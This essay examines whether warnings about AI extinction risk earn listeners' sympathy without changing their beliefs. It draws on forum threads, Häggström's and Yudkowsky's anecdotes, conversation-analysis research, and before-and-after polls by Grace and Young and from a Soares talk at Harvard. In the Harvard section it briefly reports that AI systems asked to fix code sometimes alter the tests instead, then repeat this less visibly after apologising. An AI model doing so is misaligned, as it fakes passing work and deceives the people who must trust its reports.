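# Do warnings about existential risk win sympathy without changing minds?

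## The claim, and how politeness differs from a changed mind

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Asteroids, nuclear war and engineered diseases are candidates, but in the past few years the public argument has mostly been about artificial intelligence. Some people worry that companies will build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, and fail to control it. They have worked hard to warn everyone else. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed it.

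Some people who warn others about existential risk in person describe similar reactions. The listener nods, agrees that it sounds frightening, and goes on believing what they believed before.

The claim drawn from such stories has two parts. The first is that listeners respond with sympathy but do not update, meaning they do not change how probable they think something is after hearing evidence or argument. The second is that this happens because speakers habitually present the matter as a call to save the world. The first part could be true even if the second is false. Listeners may be humouring the speaker for reasons unrelated to world-saving, in which case better phrasing would not help.

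### What advocates have reported

The claim that such warnings win sympathy without changing minds appears in *Rationality for other people*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where people argued about AI risk long before newspapers covered it. A student who wanted to recruit others to "save the world", and had not yet recruited anyone, asked for advice. One commenter replied that people usually pay more attention to claims with bigger consequences, so they heed a stranger shouting that the office is on fire before a friend who mentions an untied shoelace. But cults also vehemently make enormous claims, so past some point people give a bigger claim less of a hearing. Most people hear appeals to save the world all the time and have no good way to tell which are reliable. The commenter wrote that the obvious response is to "make sympathetic noises and refuse to update",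 which is also polite, and advised the student to stop talking about saving the world. The commenter insisted that this was more than theory, but the only support offered was the common experience of receiving such appeals.

In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Holden Karnofsky (2023), who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked people with an audience to aim for listeners who could hold a reasonable position in a detailed back-and-forth about AI. He contrasted them with listeners who merely "nod along to a high-level take" such as that AI safety is important. He blames this shallow agreement mainly on simplification, not on talk of saving the world, because the broadest version of an idea is easy to agree with and leaves out the unintuitive details that matter. He comes closest to blaming the world-saving framing when he says that shouting about AI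 as the biggest deal ever could do harm, if only by making the subject annoying.

The oldest of these observations comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a chapter drafted in August 2006 and published in 2008, he noted that the worst catastrophes on record killed tens of millions of people, and that anything much larger, especially extinction, seems to "trigger a different mode of thinking". People who would never hurt a child say that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive. People who would be horrified to learn that their own child had cancer calmly discuss the end of humanity, which includes that child. He argued that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and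 that the phrase "end of the world" belongs with prophecy, novels and films, where nobody needs expertise and a sad ending is a matter of taste.

Yudkowsky called this "only an anecdotal observation of mine" and added that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet existed. He was also writing about a different trigger, the size of the catastrophe and the words for it, whereas the LessWrong commenter was writing about the appeal to prevent it. Unlike the statement "Humanity may go extinct", the appeal "Help me save the world" asks the listener for something and gives the speaker a flattering role.

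All of this testimony comes from people who give these warnings or spend time with those who do. They remember the conversations that failed to persuade, but they may never hear from a listener who changes their mind after thinking it over for a month.

### What an update looks like in numbers

A simple rule from probability theory describes how far a given piece of evidence should move somebody. It works with odds. The listener starts with some odds that the claim is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

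new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% probability that AI will cause human extinction this century, which is odds of 1 to 9. The speaker then presents evidence that the listener judges three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The new odds are 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

That is a large update, but the speaker could easily miss it. A person at 25% who is asked whether AI will kill everyone still answers "probably not", as before. Someone who began at 1% would reach just under 3% on the same evidence and seem not to have moved. So some listeners whom advocates count as unmoved may have moved as much as the evidence warranted.

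A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and sometimes it is the right ratio to give an argument. Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* argues this from his own reading of pseudohistory. A book by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient chronology, seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading several other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive and whose theories contradicted one another. He concluded that in a field he doesn't know, false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, so he can't judge an argument by how convincing it sounds. If somebody insists on presenting one, he will agree that it makes complete sense and not change his mind at all. Alexander does this only for notoriously deceptive subjects he knows little about, but he thinks most people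 are right to do it nearly all the time. He concedes that although people who never learn this defence are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, they are also the only ones who can notice when something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

One of Alexander's examples is the doomsday argument, a statistical case that humanity will probably end comparatively soon. He says he has never heard a coherent argument against it, nor met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

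The theory about world-saving talk fits the same arithmetic. A listener weighs both the evidence and the manner of the person giving it. If, in the listener's experience, false alarms are three times as likely as true ones to come with talk of saving the world, that talk has a likelihood ratio of one third. If the two clues are independent, the listener multiplies the evidence's ratio of 3 by one third, gets 1, and stays at 10%. Without the talk, the same evidence would move the listener to 25%. The numbers are invented, but they show what the theory implies and how to test it. Researchers could give two randomly chosen groups the same argument, one with the world-saving talk and one without, and compare the probabilities they state afterwards. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

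Several other explanations could also explain why a listener nods politely without being persuaded, and they suggest different remedies. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think that reminders of death make people defensive, that people underestimate exponential growth, and that an AI takeover resembles nothing in anyone's own life. They draw these mechanisms from general psychology. If they are right, a speaker gains nothing by dropping the slogan while still talking about extinction. *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* attributes the problem to the speaker's manner. Listeners notice embarrassment, so they take a person who treats the danger as obvious and serious more seriously than one who sounds ashamed of it. On that account, the speaker can keep the alarming words. *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* considers the extinction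 frame better than talk of the far future, because it directs objections to the question that most needs settling, whether there is a high chance that everyone dies soon, rather than to whether anybody can foresee their effect on the year 30,000.

### Five things that can happen to a listener

"It backfired" and "they just nodded" describe several different outcomes. Telling them apart requires looking separately at the listener's beliefs and actions.

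| Outcome | Belief in the risk | What the speaker is likely to see |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire in the strict sense | Falls | Disagreement, or silence |
| Sympathetic response | Stays put | Agreement, then nothing |
| Belief without action | Rises | Agreement, then nothing |
| Action without belief | Stays put | A signature, a donation, a face at a meeting |
| Lost credibility | May go either way | Politeness, and fewer invitations |

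Strictly speaking, only a fall in belief counts as backfire, because the message has moved people away from what it says. To detect it, researchers need to know what the listeners would have believed without the message, which usually requires an experiment with a comparison group. Everything else in the table is backfire only in a looser sense, if at all.

A speaker can't tell listeners who are only sympathetic from those who believe the warning but don't act on it. This is the main reason advocates' stories are hard to interpret, and it makes polls hard to interpret too. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet no mass movement has followed. That looks like belief without action, but they also cite research in which the public rates catastrophic risks from AI as unlikely, so much of the concern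 may be a polite answer to a worrying question.

People can fail to act on a warning whether or not they believe it. Yudkowsky describes the bystander experiments of the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke seep under the door of a room. Of people sitting alone, 75% reported it. When three unsuspecting people were in the room, someone reported it only 38% of the time, and a subject seated with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time. Psychologists usually give two explanations. People in a group each leave the job to someone else, which they can do while believing there is a fire. They also see that others look calm and conclude that there is no emergency. A listener who hears about extinction and sees everyone else carrying on as normal could be doing either.

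When people act without being convinced, it gets less attention because the person asking is pleased. A commenter in *Rationality for other people* recommended raising a general problem and then proposing one specific thing to do about it, and remarked that a connection between the two is "disappointingly unnecessary in many cases." People also sign things because a friend asks them to.

Karnofsky describes a case in which someone tells a friend that AI could soon be enormously powerful, and that building it carelessly could be a disaster. The friend takes in only the first half, because it is easier to grasp, and rushes to help the right country build AI first. Karnofsky says he has seen something like this in several significant instances, which he does not identify. The friend believes part of the message more strongly than before and acts against its purpose. No belief has moved away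 from what the speaker said, so this is not a backfire, though people will call it one and it may be worse.

*Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a post by a graduate student in mathematics, describes how a speaker can lose credibility. Most fellow students who had heard of Yudkowsky found some of his claims unbelievable, especially those that seemed to give his own work a unique importance for the planet's survival. The post argues that a listener who thinks "boo" at one claim soon reacts the same way to the speaker's whole cause, and ends up less willing to consider existential risk than before. The student drew on acquaintances' reactions and had no measurements. In a note added in 2014, the student said that the post relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of Yudkowsky's institute and that its concerns had mattered less than it supposed. One reply shows why lost credibility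 needs its own row, separate from changes in belief. A newcomer wrote that Yudkowsky and others had persuaded them to take technological risks much more seriously, but that the community's behaviour made them wonder whether they wanted to be associated with it.

### Why a yes is weak evidence

Survey researchers have two terms for polite agreement. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, and a demand effect occurs when respondents give the answer they think the questioner wants.

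Acquiescence inflates the level of agreement. Say 70% of people accept the statement "AI could cause human extinction", and assume that a fifth of those who don't hold the view say yes to anything. The 70% then contains everyone who holds the view plus a fifth of everyone else, and the true share is

(0.70 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 62.5%

The one-fifth figure is an assumption for illustration. At that rate, the correction is small for a popular statement but large for an unpopular one, where an apparent 30% agreement falls to 12.5%. Pollsters can guard against this bias by putting the opposite statement to half the sample.

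A demand effect is more troublesome in a before-and-after survey, because it can be mistaken for persuasion. Suppose the share of people who truly agree stays at 62.5% after they hear a talk on extinction from a speaker who plainly hopes to convince them. If the share of the unpersuaded who say yes out of courtesy rises from one fifth to two fifths, measured agreement rises from 70% to 77.5% even though nobody has changed their mind.

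### From a nod to a costly act

Measures differ in how hard they are to fake. A nod is the easiest, because it takes no effort and the person who wants it is watching. A rating, such as "how concerned are you, from one to five?", is usually more private, but both kinds of politeness can still affect it. A stated probability is harder to fake, because few people know whether 4% or 8% is the courteous answer, and a researcher can compare the number with the one the same person gave earlier. Even so, a respondent who has guessed the study's purpose can raise the number. Economists sometimes pay for accurate forecasts to discourage this, but no one who correctly predicted extinction could collect the payment.

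A delayed answer is even harder to fake. If somebody else asks a few weeks later, most of the wish to please the speaker has gone, but a real change of mind should remain. A drop in agreement over those weeks is harder to interpret, since people also forget arguments that did persuade them. An act that requires personal sacrifice, such as giving money, changing jobs or risking one's reputation among colleagues, is the hardest to fake.

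An act can be hard to fake and still be a poor gauge of belief, because what people do also depends on efficacy, the belief that an action would work and that one is able to take it. Someone who puts the risk at 25% but sees nothing useful to do will do nothing, while someone who puts it at 1% may spend a Saturday at a protest because their partner is going. Signing a petition takes only a few seconds, so it is closer to a rating than to an act that is hard to fake. The best way to measure whether minds change is to ask people for a probability before they hear the argument and again some weeks later, and to compare their answers with those of people who never heard it.

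## Friends and journalists who comfort the speaker

Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology, writes and speaks about the risk that a superintelligent AI will take control of the world from humanity. In December 2025 he described a conversation he has fairly often with friends and acquaintances who don't share this worry but know how much it occupies him. When they ask what he has been up to, he refuses to whitewash the situation or pretend that he has had much success in improving it, and they become kinder as his answer gets darker.

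Häggström often gets annoyed when a friend comforts him. He admits that this seems bad of him, since people ought not to resent kindness. But he senses that the friend, who doesn't think the risk is real, has begun to address his state of mind instead of AI. Friends rarely say outright that it must be tough to live with the fear that the world is about to end, because subtler cues convey the same thing. He had reacted similarly a few months earlier to an invitation to a panel called, in translation, "AI: opportunities and fears". He agreed to take part only if the organisers changed "fears" to "risks", which they did.

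Friends who tell the speaker "that must be hard for you" express concern without agreeing to anything about AI, so they differ slightly from listeners who nod along.

### The three replies Häggström tried

The smoothest reply is to change the subject, which keeps the chat pleasant but leaves Häggström dissatisfied, because he thinks the matter is so important that he should discuss it at every opportunity.

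Häggström has also tried ignoring the invitations to talk about his feelings and detailing what he and others could do. Four or five years earlier, he might have talked mainly about technical research on getting AI systems to do what people want. He no longer thinks that research has much chance of preventing a catastrophe without help from politics and legislation, so the conversation soon turns to government. The friend then asks about China, Trump and relentless market forces. Häggström considers these questions valid and extremely difficult. A moderately clever friend who is only playing devil's advocate can win the argument, and may conclude that Häggström has no feasible plan and is wasting people's time. Whether he has a plan has no bearing on whether the danger exists.

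In a later comment, Häggström said that what he finds most unpleasant about these exchanges is how friends who reject the premise almost always sound condescending to him when they discuss what would follow if it were true. He doesn't blame them much. He imagines a deeply religious friend who fears that a sibling will burn in hell for being in a same-sex relationship, and who wants advice that takes hell for granted. He doubts he could give it without condescending. He would much rather argue about whether the premise is true.

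Häggström's other approach is to say openly that he is talking about a global risk while the friend is talking about what that risk does to his mind. He accepts that he might feel better if he thought less about AI. Religion or opium might also help, he says, but they would do nothing about the danger, and the suggestion offends him. He also keeps telling the friend that everyone faces the same danger, so the friend has as much reason as he does to work on a solution. At least one such conversation turned unpleasant. A commenter objected that the friend disputes this very point, so Häggström is telling them that he has ignored their view of the facts. He agreed that saying this typically doesn't lead to a good discussion.

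Häggström hasn't found a reply he is happy with. His account is one person's recollection of what friends said and how they said it. He didn't ask any of them how probable they thought an AI catastrophe was, before or after they talked, so some may have changed their estimates a little without his noticing.

### Journalists who ask how he is coping

Yudkowsky describes a similar experience with the press in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, an essay from the same month. Journalists sometimes ask him how he is coping with the end of the world. He usually replies that he has a great distaste for drama and remembers that it's not about him. He thinks most of them plan to write about a tortured soul and an imaginary apocalypse, so that readers can stare at him like children looking at a strange animal in a zoo. He says almost all of them did this before ChatGPT appeared, and many still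 do. But he grants that some journalists have since become worried and want to know whether there is a key to coping.

One commenter, whom another identified as David Gross, found this too cynical. Gross could imagine being a journalist and asking the question in earnest. Gross argued that if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, everyone else will eventually have to cope with it too, and might find that easier after learning how Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky answered that he would treat the question very differently if it came from someone who had started to seem worried. He thinks he can usually tell the two kinds of journalist apart, but said he may overestimate how much he can deduce from tone and context. Another commenter added that if the journalist is sincere, brushing off the question wastes a real chance to influence the public discussion.

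The essay provides better evidence for Gross's side than Gross's thought experiment does. LessWrong readers also ask Yudkowsky how he deals emotionally with the end of the world. Raymond Arnold, who pressed him to write the essay, had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about existential risk and found the advice helpful. So people who take the danger seriously ask about feelings too, sometimes for that reason.

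Believers may also ask a speaker how they are coping, so the question is limited evidence of doubt. Suppose that three in four of the people a speaker meets are doubters, and that 80% of doubters and 50% of believers ask. Doubters are then 1.6 times as likely to ask, so being asked raises the probability that the person is a doubter from 75% to about 83%. These figures are invented, but the speaker will learn little from the question unless believers hardly ever ask it.

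### What sympathy does in a conversation

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk in fine detail, can describe more precisely what Häggström's friends are doing. In *Stance, Alignment, and Affiliation During Storytelling*, Stivers (2008) examined video of about 40 stories that Americans told face to face and distinguished two things a good listener does. Listeners align when they cooperate with the activity, which during a story means letting the teller keep talking and perhaps murmuring "mm hm". They affiliate when they endorse the teller's attitude to the events, such as finding them funny, sad or outrageous.

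Listeners who nod in the middle of a story affiliate with the teller as well as aligning, whereas a murmur only aligns. By nodding, they claim to understand how things looked to the teller and accept that perspective, whether or not they agree with it. In a footnote, Stivers mentions a patient who tells her doctor why she is afraid that a lump might be cancer. The doctor nods, and the patient takes the nods as acceptance of how she came to be concerned, not as confirmation that she has cancer. Advocates are therefore mistaken if they count nods as signs of belief.

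A nod is enough during a story, but at the end the teller expects the listener to show the same attitude toward it, and treats anything less as a lack of interest. In one recording, two friends recalled riding skateboards down the steepest hills they could find while wearing ridiculous helmets. Their listener only nodded. They added more details but got no further response, and one of them remarked that the listener "could give a damn".

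If the same expectation applies when Häggström finishes his account, a friend who merely nods will seem cold. "That sounds awful" fits better, and somebody who doubts every word about AI can say it sincerely. A grimmer account also calls for stronger sympathy, which would explain why friends become kinder as the talk gets darker, even if their beliefs never change. This explanation goes beyond the evidence, because the stories Stivers quotes are about neighbours, parties and basketball, and she had no reason to measure what the listeners believed.

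Friends could also say that they disagree, but they might avoid it because disagreeing is awkward. In 1984 the sociologist Anita Pomerantz showed that people usually agree quickly and plainly, but when they disagree, they tend to hesitate, begin with "well", or agree a little first. The pattern reverses when people criticise themselves. If a friend says "I'm useless at this", the usual response is to contradict them. Häggström's account contains both a claim about AI, which is awkward to dispute, and an admission that he has achieved little, which a friend will want to soften. A friend who comforts him can avoid arguing about AI without having to lie.

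If this is the main reason people comfort the speaker, they should mostly stop when they don't have to face the speaker. In an anonymous questionnaire, the same doubters would say they disagree.

Research on how people talk about their troubles helps explain why Häggström and his friends misunderstand each other. Jefferson (1988), in *On the sequential organization of troubles talk in ordinary conversation*, found that such talk has recurring parts that come in a rough order, though some conversations depart from it. Jefferson and John Lee had earlier contrasted telling a trouble, where attention belongs on the teller and their experiences, with a "service encounter", where it belongs on a problem to be solved. A conversation goes wrong when one person is telling a trouble and the other is treating it as a problem to solve, or the reverse.

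Usually the listener is too practical. Holmes, Toerien and Jackson (2017), in *The interactional bind of "Just [do X]"*, analyse a phone call in which Katharine tells her friend Jenny about a very bad score on the American law school admission test. Katharine says that she had been hysterical and has only now stopped crying. Jenny asks what somebody else scored, asks whether Katharine will take the test again, urges her to, and eventually suggests that she just study differently. Katharine resists each attempt to move from her distress to a plan. Jefferson and Lee explained such resistance by saying that a person who accepts advice takes on the role of someone receiving instruction, and so gives up the entitlements of someone with a trouble.

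Häggström has the opposite experience. He presents a problem to be solved and gets the comfort that Katharine wanted. The misunderstanding is easy to make because the conversation began when a friend asked about his life. When he insists that everyone is in the same boat, he is asking the friend to stop comforting him and become another person in danger. That is a much bigger change of role than the one Katharine refused, and the friend sees no reason to make it.

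Couper-Kuhlen, a linguist who studied how people respond to stories of complaint, classes claims of understanding as affiliative (supportive of the teller), but does not class factual follow-up questions that way. A friend who asks "why would an AI want that?" may therefore sound less caring than one who says "I can see why you're upset", even though the first friend does more to find out whether the claim is true. A speaker who wants listeners to weigh the evidence should probably welcome the question.

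### Near and far

Another possible explanation is that extinction feels so remote that people treat it as a matter of ideals. This explanation draws on construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about events that are far off in time, far away, unlikely, or going to happen to someone else. They focus on why something would be worth doing and neglect how to do it. In one early experiment, students choosing an assignment for the near future gave more weight to how easy it was, while those choosing for later gave more weight to how interesting it was.

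The economist Robin Hanson developed this into a broader account of "near" and "far" thinking on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*. He proposed that people use far thinking largely to make a good impression, because opinions about remote matters rarely have consequences for them, and save near thinking for decisions that will affect them. On this view, a listener who hears about the end of humanity expresses the feelings a decent person should have, then returns to everyday decisions such as what to cook. They aren't being dishonest, because they never treated the subject as one that required a decision.

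The idea fits Häggström's conversations quite well. His friend can see his distress, while the catastrophe is in the future and, to the friend, imaginary. But the friend can also do something about Häggström's mood right away and can't do anything about AI. That would explain why the friend comforts him, without any theory of abstraction.

The evidence for the psychology behind Hanson's idea has also weakened. In 2015, Soderberg and colleagues pooled more than two hundred experiments and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstract thinking. Maier and colleagues reanalysed that collection in 2022 and found strong signs that successful experiments had been more likely to be published than unsuccessful ones. Correcting for this greatly reduced the estimated effect. Calderon and colleagues (2020) repeated earlier experiments on whether people think about unlikely events more abstractly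 and did not reproduce the original result. This part of the theory matters most for a listener who doubts the danger. Psychologists have therefore not established that advocates' attempts to make extinction feel "nearer" to their audience will work.

Even if the theory were sound, it would not show that remoteness causes disbelief, because it counts improbability as a kind of distance. A friend who already considers an AI catastrophe very unlikely would treat it as far away for that reason, even if Häggström says it may be only a few years off.

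### Calm company

Calm company could also keep a listener from believing a warning, as it may have done in Latané and Darley's smoke experiment, published in 1968. People who sat alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. If people in groups of three had each behaved independently and like those who were alone, at least one person would have reported it in

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

of the groups, but someone did so in only 38%.

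Latané and Darley interviewed their subjects afterwards. Those who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire but steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer a questionnaire honestly. They may have invented these explanations to excuse themselves. But if the answers were honest, the calm people around them had changed what the subjects believed as well as what they were willing to do in front of others.

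In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky used the experiment to explain why people weren't reacting to AI. He argued that smoke may be enough evidence of a fire, but an alarm also lets people leave without losing face, because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. He expected no comparable signal before AI became as generally capable as people, and so no moment when worrying about it would become socially safe.

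Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, criticised this in a 2021 essay, *Beyond fire alarms*. She doubted that real alarms work mainly by sparing people embarrassment, because people often ignore them and because they also give new evidence that something is wrong. She also pointed out that people come to act on other dangers without any single decisive signal, as evidence builds up and those who speak make it easier for others to join them. If she is right, advocates have many ways to help a group overcome its reluctance and need not wait for an alarm that will never come.

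The experiment applies to Häggström's friends only by analogy. They can't see the danger themselves and have only his word for it, and most of the people they know are calm. If they take that calm as evidence that nothing is wrong, they may doubt him before he has said anything. Yudkowsky refuses to act like somebody driven mad by impending doom, and a journalist may take his calm as the same kind of evidence. But if a speaker is visibly distressed, a kind listener may attend to the distress instead of to AI.

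### Which comes first, the sympathy or the doubt?

All these mechanisms could lead someone who doesn't believe the warning to sympathize with the speaker, but it is much less clear that any of them would cause the disbelief.

Häggström set out to describe conversations with people who had not accepted his view, so everyone in his account doubted him before they began comforting him. If a friend began to worry, stopped consoling him and started asking what to do, his description would leave that conversation out. His friends become kinder as he becomes gloomier, but that doesn't settle whether his warnings change minds either, since a doubter will offer more comfort to a friend in more distress.

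One commenter compared hearing these warnings to meeting an evangelist for a religion one rejects. The evangelist is sincerely concerned, warns of immense unseen forces, and wants the listener to adopt a whole worldview. A kind listener sympathises without taking that worldview seriously, and may become less kind if the evangelist persists. In this comparison, the listener disbelieves from the start and sympathises out of politeness, so expressing the sympathy differently or withholding it would not convert anybody.

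Other commenters disagreed about where the disbelief comes from. One thought the basic case for existential risk was so obvious that most people who dismiss it entirely must have an emotional motive. Another replied with the example of an open-minded philosophy professor who had raised a series of specific doubts. The commenter could answer some of them, but each needed a long discussion, and they never resolved a disagreement about whether moral truths exist. The professor took the danger somewhat seriously but wasn't very concerned, having spent years among philosophers, students and colleagues who wanted to convince him of strange things. The commenter thought addressing his feelings would not have helped much, because his objections were about the argument. The first commenter then gave a little more weight to faulty reasoning as an explanation, and less to motive.

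Sympathy could still help preserve a doubt the listener already had. Once a friend has begun to console someone, it feels unkind to check whether the fear is justified, and if neither of them returns to the evidence, nothing prompts the friend to reconsider. Researchers could test this by having the same worried speaker give listeners the same account of AI risk, randomly assigning half to respond supportively and half to question the speaker about the facts, and comparing how much each group's stated probabilities changed. If the supportive listeners' estimates changed less, comforting would be part of the reason they stayed doubtful, but if both groups' estimates changed equally, it would only be a symptom of their doubt.

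Häggström's conversations offer little evidence that talk of saving the world is to blame. The commenter who drew the comparison with evangelists had described people like him as concerned for every human's immortal soul, meaning a consciousness that would live on after superintelligence arrived. Häggström agreed that such talk may put people off, and said that his own concern used to be more utopian. He now worries mainly about whether he, the people he loves and the other eight billion people alive will make it into the 2030s and 2040s, yet his friends comfort him anyway.

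## Two before-and-after polls: an online sample and a Harvard audience

Häggström could easily have missed a small change of mind among his friends. A pollster can detect one by asking for a probability, presenting an argument and asking again. Grace and Young (2024), in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, did this with Americans they recruited online. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did it with people who had come to hear a talk about human extinction. Both polls measured stated probabilities over an hour or so at most. Nobody checked what the participants believed or did a month later.

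### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

Katja Grace, who criticised the fire-alarm theory, and Nathan Young wrote a list of arguments that AI is an existential risk. They were curious whether the arguments they found weakest would also seem weak to the public. AI Impacts published the list on August 13, 2024, and the poll results on September 4. About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Grace and Young found them through Positly, a recruiting service for online studies, and apparently selected them only for being in America.

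Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it, wrote what they thought of it, and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5. Finally, they estimated the probability again, so the poll could show whether people who found an argument compelling also changed their estimates.

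Ten of the arguments were real, and they appear in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024). Some concern powerful new agents. The "second species" argument, for instance, is that we dominate other animals because we think and cooperate better, so an AI that does both better than we do will dominate us. Others start from more familiar problems. AI may help people invent dangerous technologies faster, or give one group the power to impose a future that everyone else would consider catastrophic. One argument is simply that experts take the risk seriously.

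The eleventh was a control. Grace and Young introduced it, like the rest, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It measured how much people's answers change when they answer the same question twice with something irrelevant in between.

### When the objections stood underneath

At first, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument without answering them. Against the second-species argument, they objected that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them, and that powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out.

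After seeing these objections, 21 people lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Those who lowered it had often just said the argument was fairly compelling. If the 28 people who changed their answer had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 1.3% of the time (two-sided sign test). So the fall was probably not due to chance, although only 40 people took part.

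The result confused Grace and Young, who came to suspect that the counterarguments were responsible. They removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, and the answers rose overall. In the main round, 20% of people raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. Among people who changed their answer, a quarter raised it when the counterarguments were included, compared with about 57% when they weren't. However, this compares separate rounds rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else may have differed.

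The page contained a case for worrying and a case against it, so the fall was not strictly a backfire. A reader who thought the case against was better had good reason to become less worried, and could still sincerely call the case for worrying compelling. A listener who praises a warning and then lowers their estimate may likewise have weighed the whole discussion carefully.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that an unanswered objection does make a message less persuasive, but usually only a little. *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) summarises an earlier meta-analysis of such experiments. Compared with messages that ignored objections, those that raised and refuted them were more persuasive (an average correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies), while those that mentioned them without refuting them were less persuasive (−0.05 across 65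 studies). If half of all listeners are persuaded overall, a correlation of 0.08 means that refuting objections persuades roughly 54% of listeners and ignoring them persuades 46%.

An effect of that size wouldn't turn a modest rise into a three-to-one fall. With only forty people, the poll may have exaggerated the fall. Or perhaps the objections were unusually damaging, since each argument was only a few lines long and often had two or three objections beneath it. One reader of the poll suggested following each counterargument with a reply, but admitted that this might just reverse the result again. O'Keefe's figures suggest that speakers do better to raise objections and answer them than to hope nobody thinks of them.

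### How small a rise of 1.3 points is

Without counterarguments, the real arguments raised the average probability by about 1.3%. Read as percentage points, and starting from the poll's overall average of 24%, that is a move to 25.3%. In odds:

0.24 / 0.76 ≈ 0.316, and 0.253 / 0.747 ≈ 0.339

0.339 / 0.316 ≈ 1.07

So the average participant behaved roughly as though the argument had a likelihood ratio of 1.07. About sixteen independent arguments of that strength would equal one piece of evidence with a ratio of 3. If the 1.3% is instead a relative increase, the average rose only to about 24.3%, and the ratio is 1.02. Both ratios are rough, because they treat an average of many people's probabilities as one person's.

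Even the direction of the shift is somewhat doubtful. If the percentages refer to all 500 people in the main round, about 100 moved up and 75 moved down, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

The music argument, which was the control, came third from bottom at raising probabilities, so two of the real arguments did worse. It also came third from top at being compelling. If none of the eleven texts had any effect, the control would still land in the bottom three 3 times out of 11, so its low position is weak evidence that the real arguments worked. Grace and Young call the result a bit of a blow to the idea that arguments are more compelling than random noise and that the public can tell. The high rating for compellingness is easier to excuse, because a participant could sensibly find the text a compelling argument that AI will change music and overlook or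 ignore the line that called it a threat to humanity.

All eleven arguments scored between 2 and 3 out of 5 on average, and the ratings were only loosely related to how far people's probabilities moved. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their probability from 26% to 0%. This resembles the praise without belief that advocates complain about, though here the participant had no friend to be polite to. But the participant's written comment is hard to follow, and careless answers can also produce contradictions like this.

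The answer format also affected the results. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers far more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Button users gave substantially lower probabilities before they had read anything. Young attributes this to the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" making low answers seem more acceptable. Changing the form could therefore shift people's stated beliefs more than reading a real argument, which shifted them by about a point.

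Appeals to expert opinion raised probabilities the least, which surprised Grace because people constantly use them in public. A reader offered a good explanation, which was that the argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, and many participants had started higher. Someone who says 24% and then learns that experts say 5% should lower their estimate if they understand the evidence.

The arguments that did best were about ordinary human affairs going out of control, such as people misusing their power, inventing dangerous tools or being unable to keep up with events. Arguments about bad new agents ranked lower. This is weak evidence that speakers should leave those agents out, because each argument had only about 45 readers in the main round, and if one in five moved up, that is nine people. Grace and Young called their poll "small and scrappy", without careful analysis or error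 checking, and hoped somebody else would run a better one.

### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and coauthor with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises other speakers to talk about the danger without embarrassment. On March 11, 2026, he discussed the book at Harvard with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and is the university's associate director of science education. The listing, Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), carried the subtitle "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", so the audience knew the book's argument beforehand.

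Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. According to *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, he began by describing mad scientists who breed incredibly intelligent razor crabs and plan to give them control of factories and weapons. He said people might laugh, but they should worry a little once the crabs show progress, and certainly before the crabs win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He then showed headlines about AI systems winning gold medals there.

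Soares mainly argued that developers train AI systems without designing their inner workings, so the systems acquire drives that only approximate what anyone wanted. He compared this to evolution, which gave humans a desire for sex that led to children until they invented birth control. An AI told to repair a program sometimes alters the tests instead, and if someone objects, it may apologise and then do it again less visibly. Soares wanted the world to stop developing superintelligence but keep self-driving cars, medical AI and chatbots.

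The lecture made a very direct appeal to save the world, and the audience's probabilities still rose. This suggests that such appeals don't always stop people from listening.

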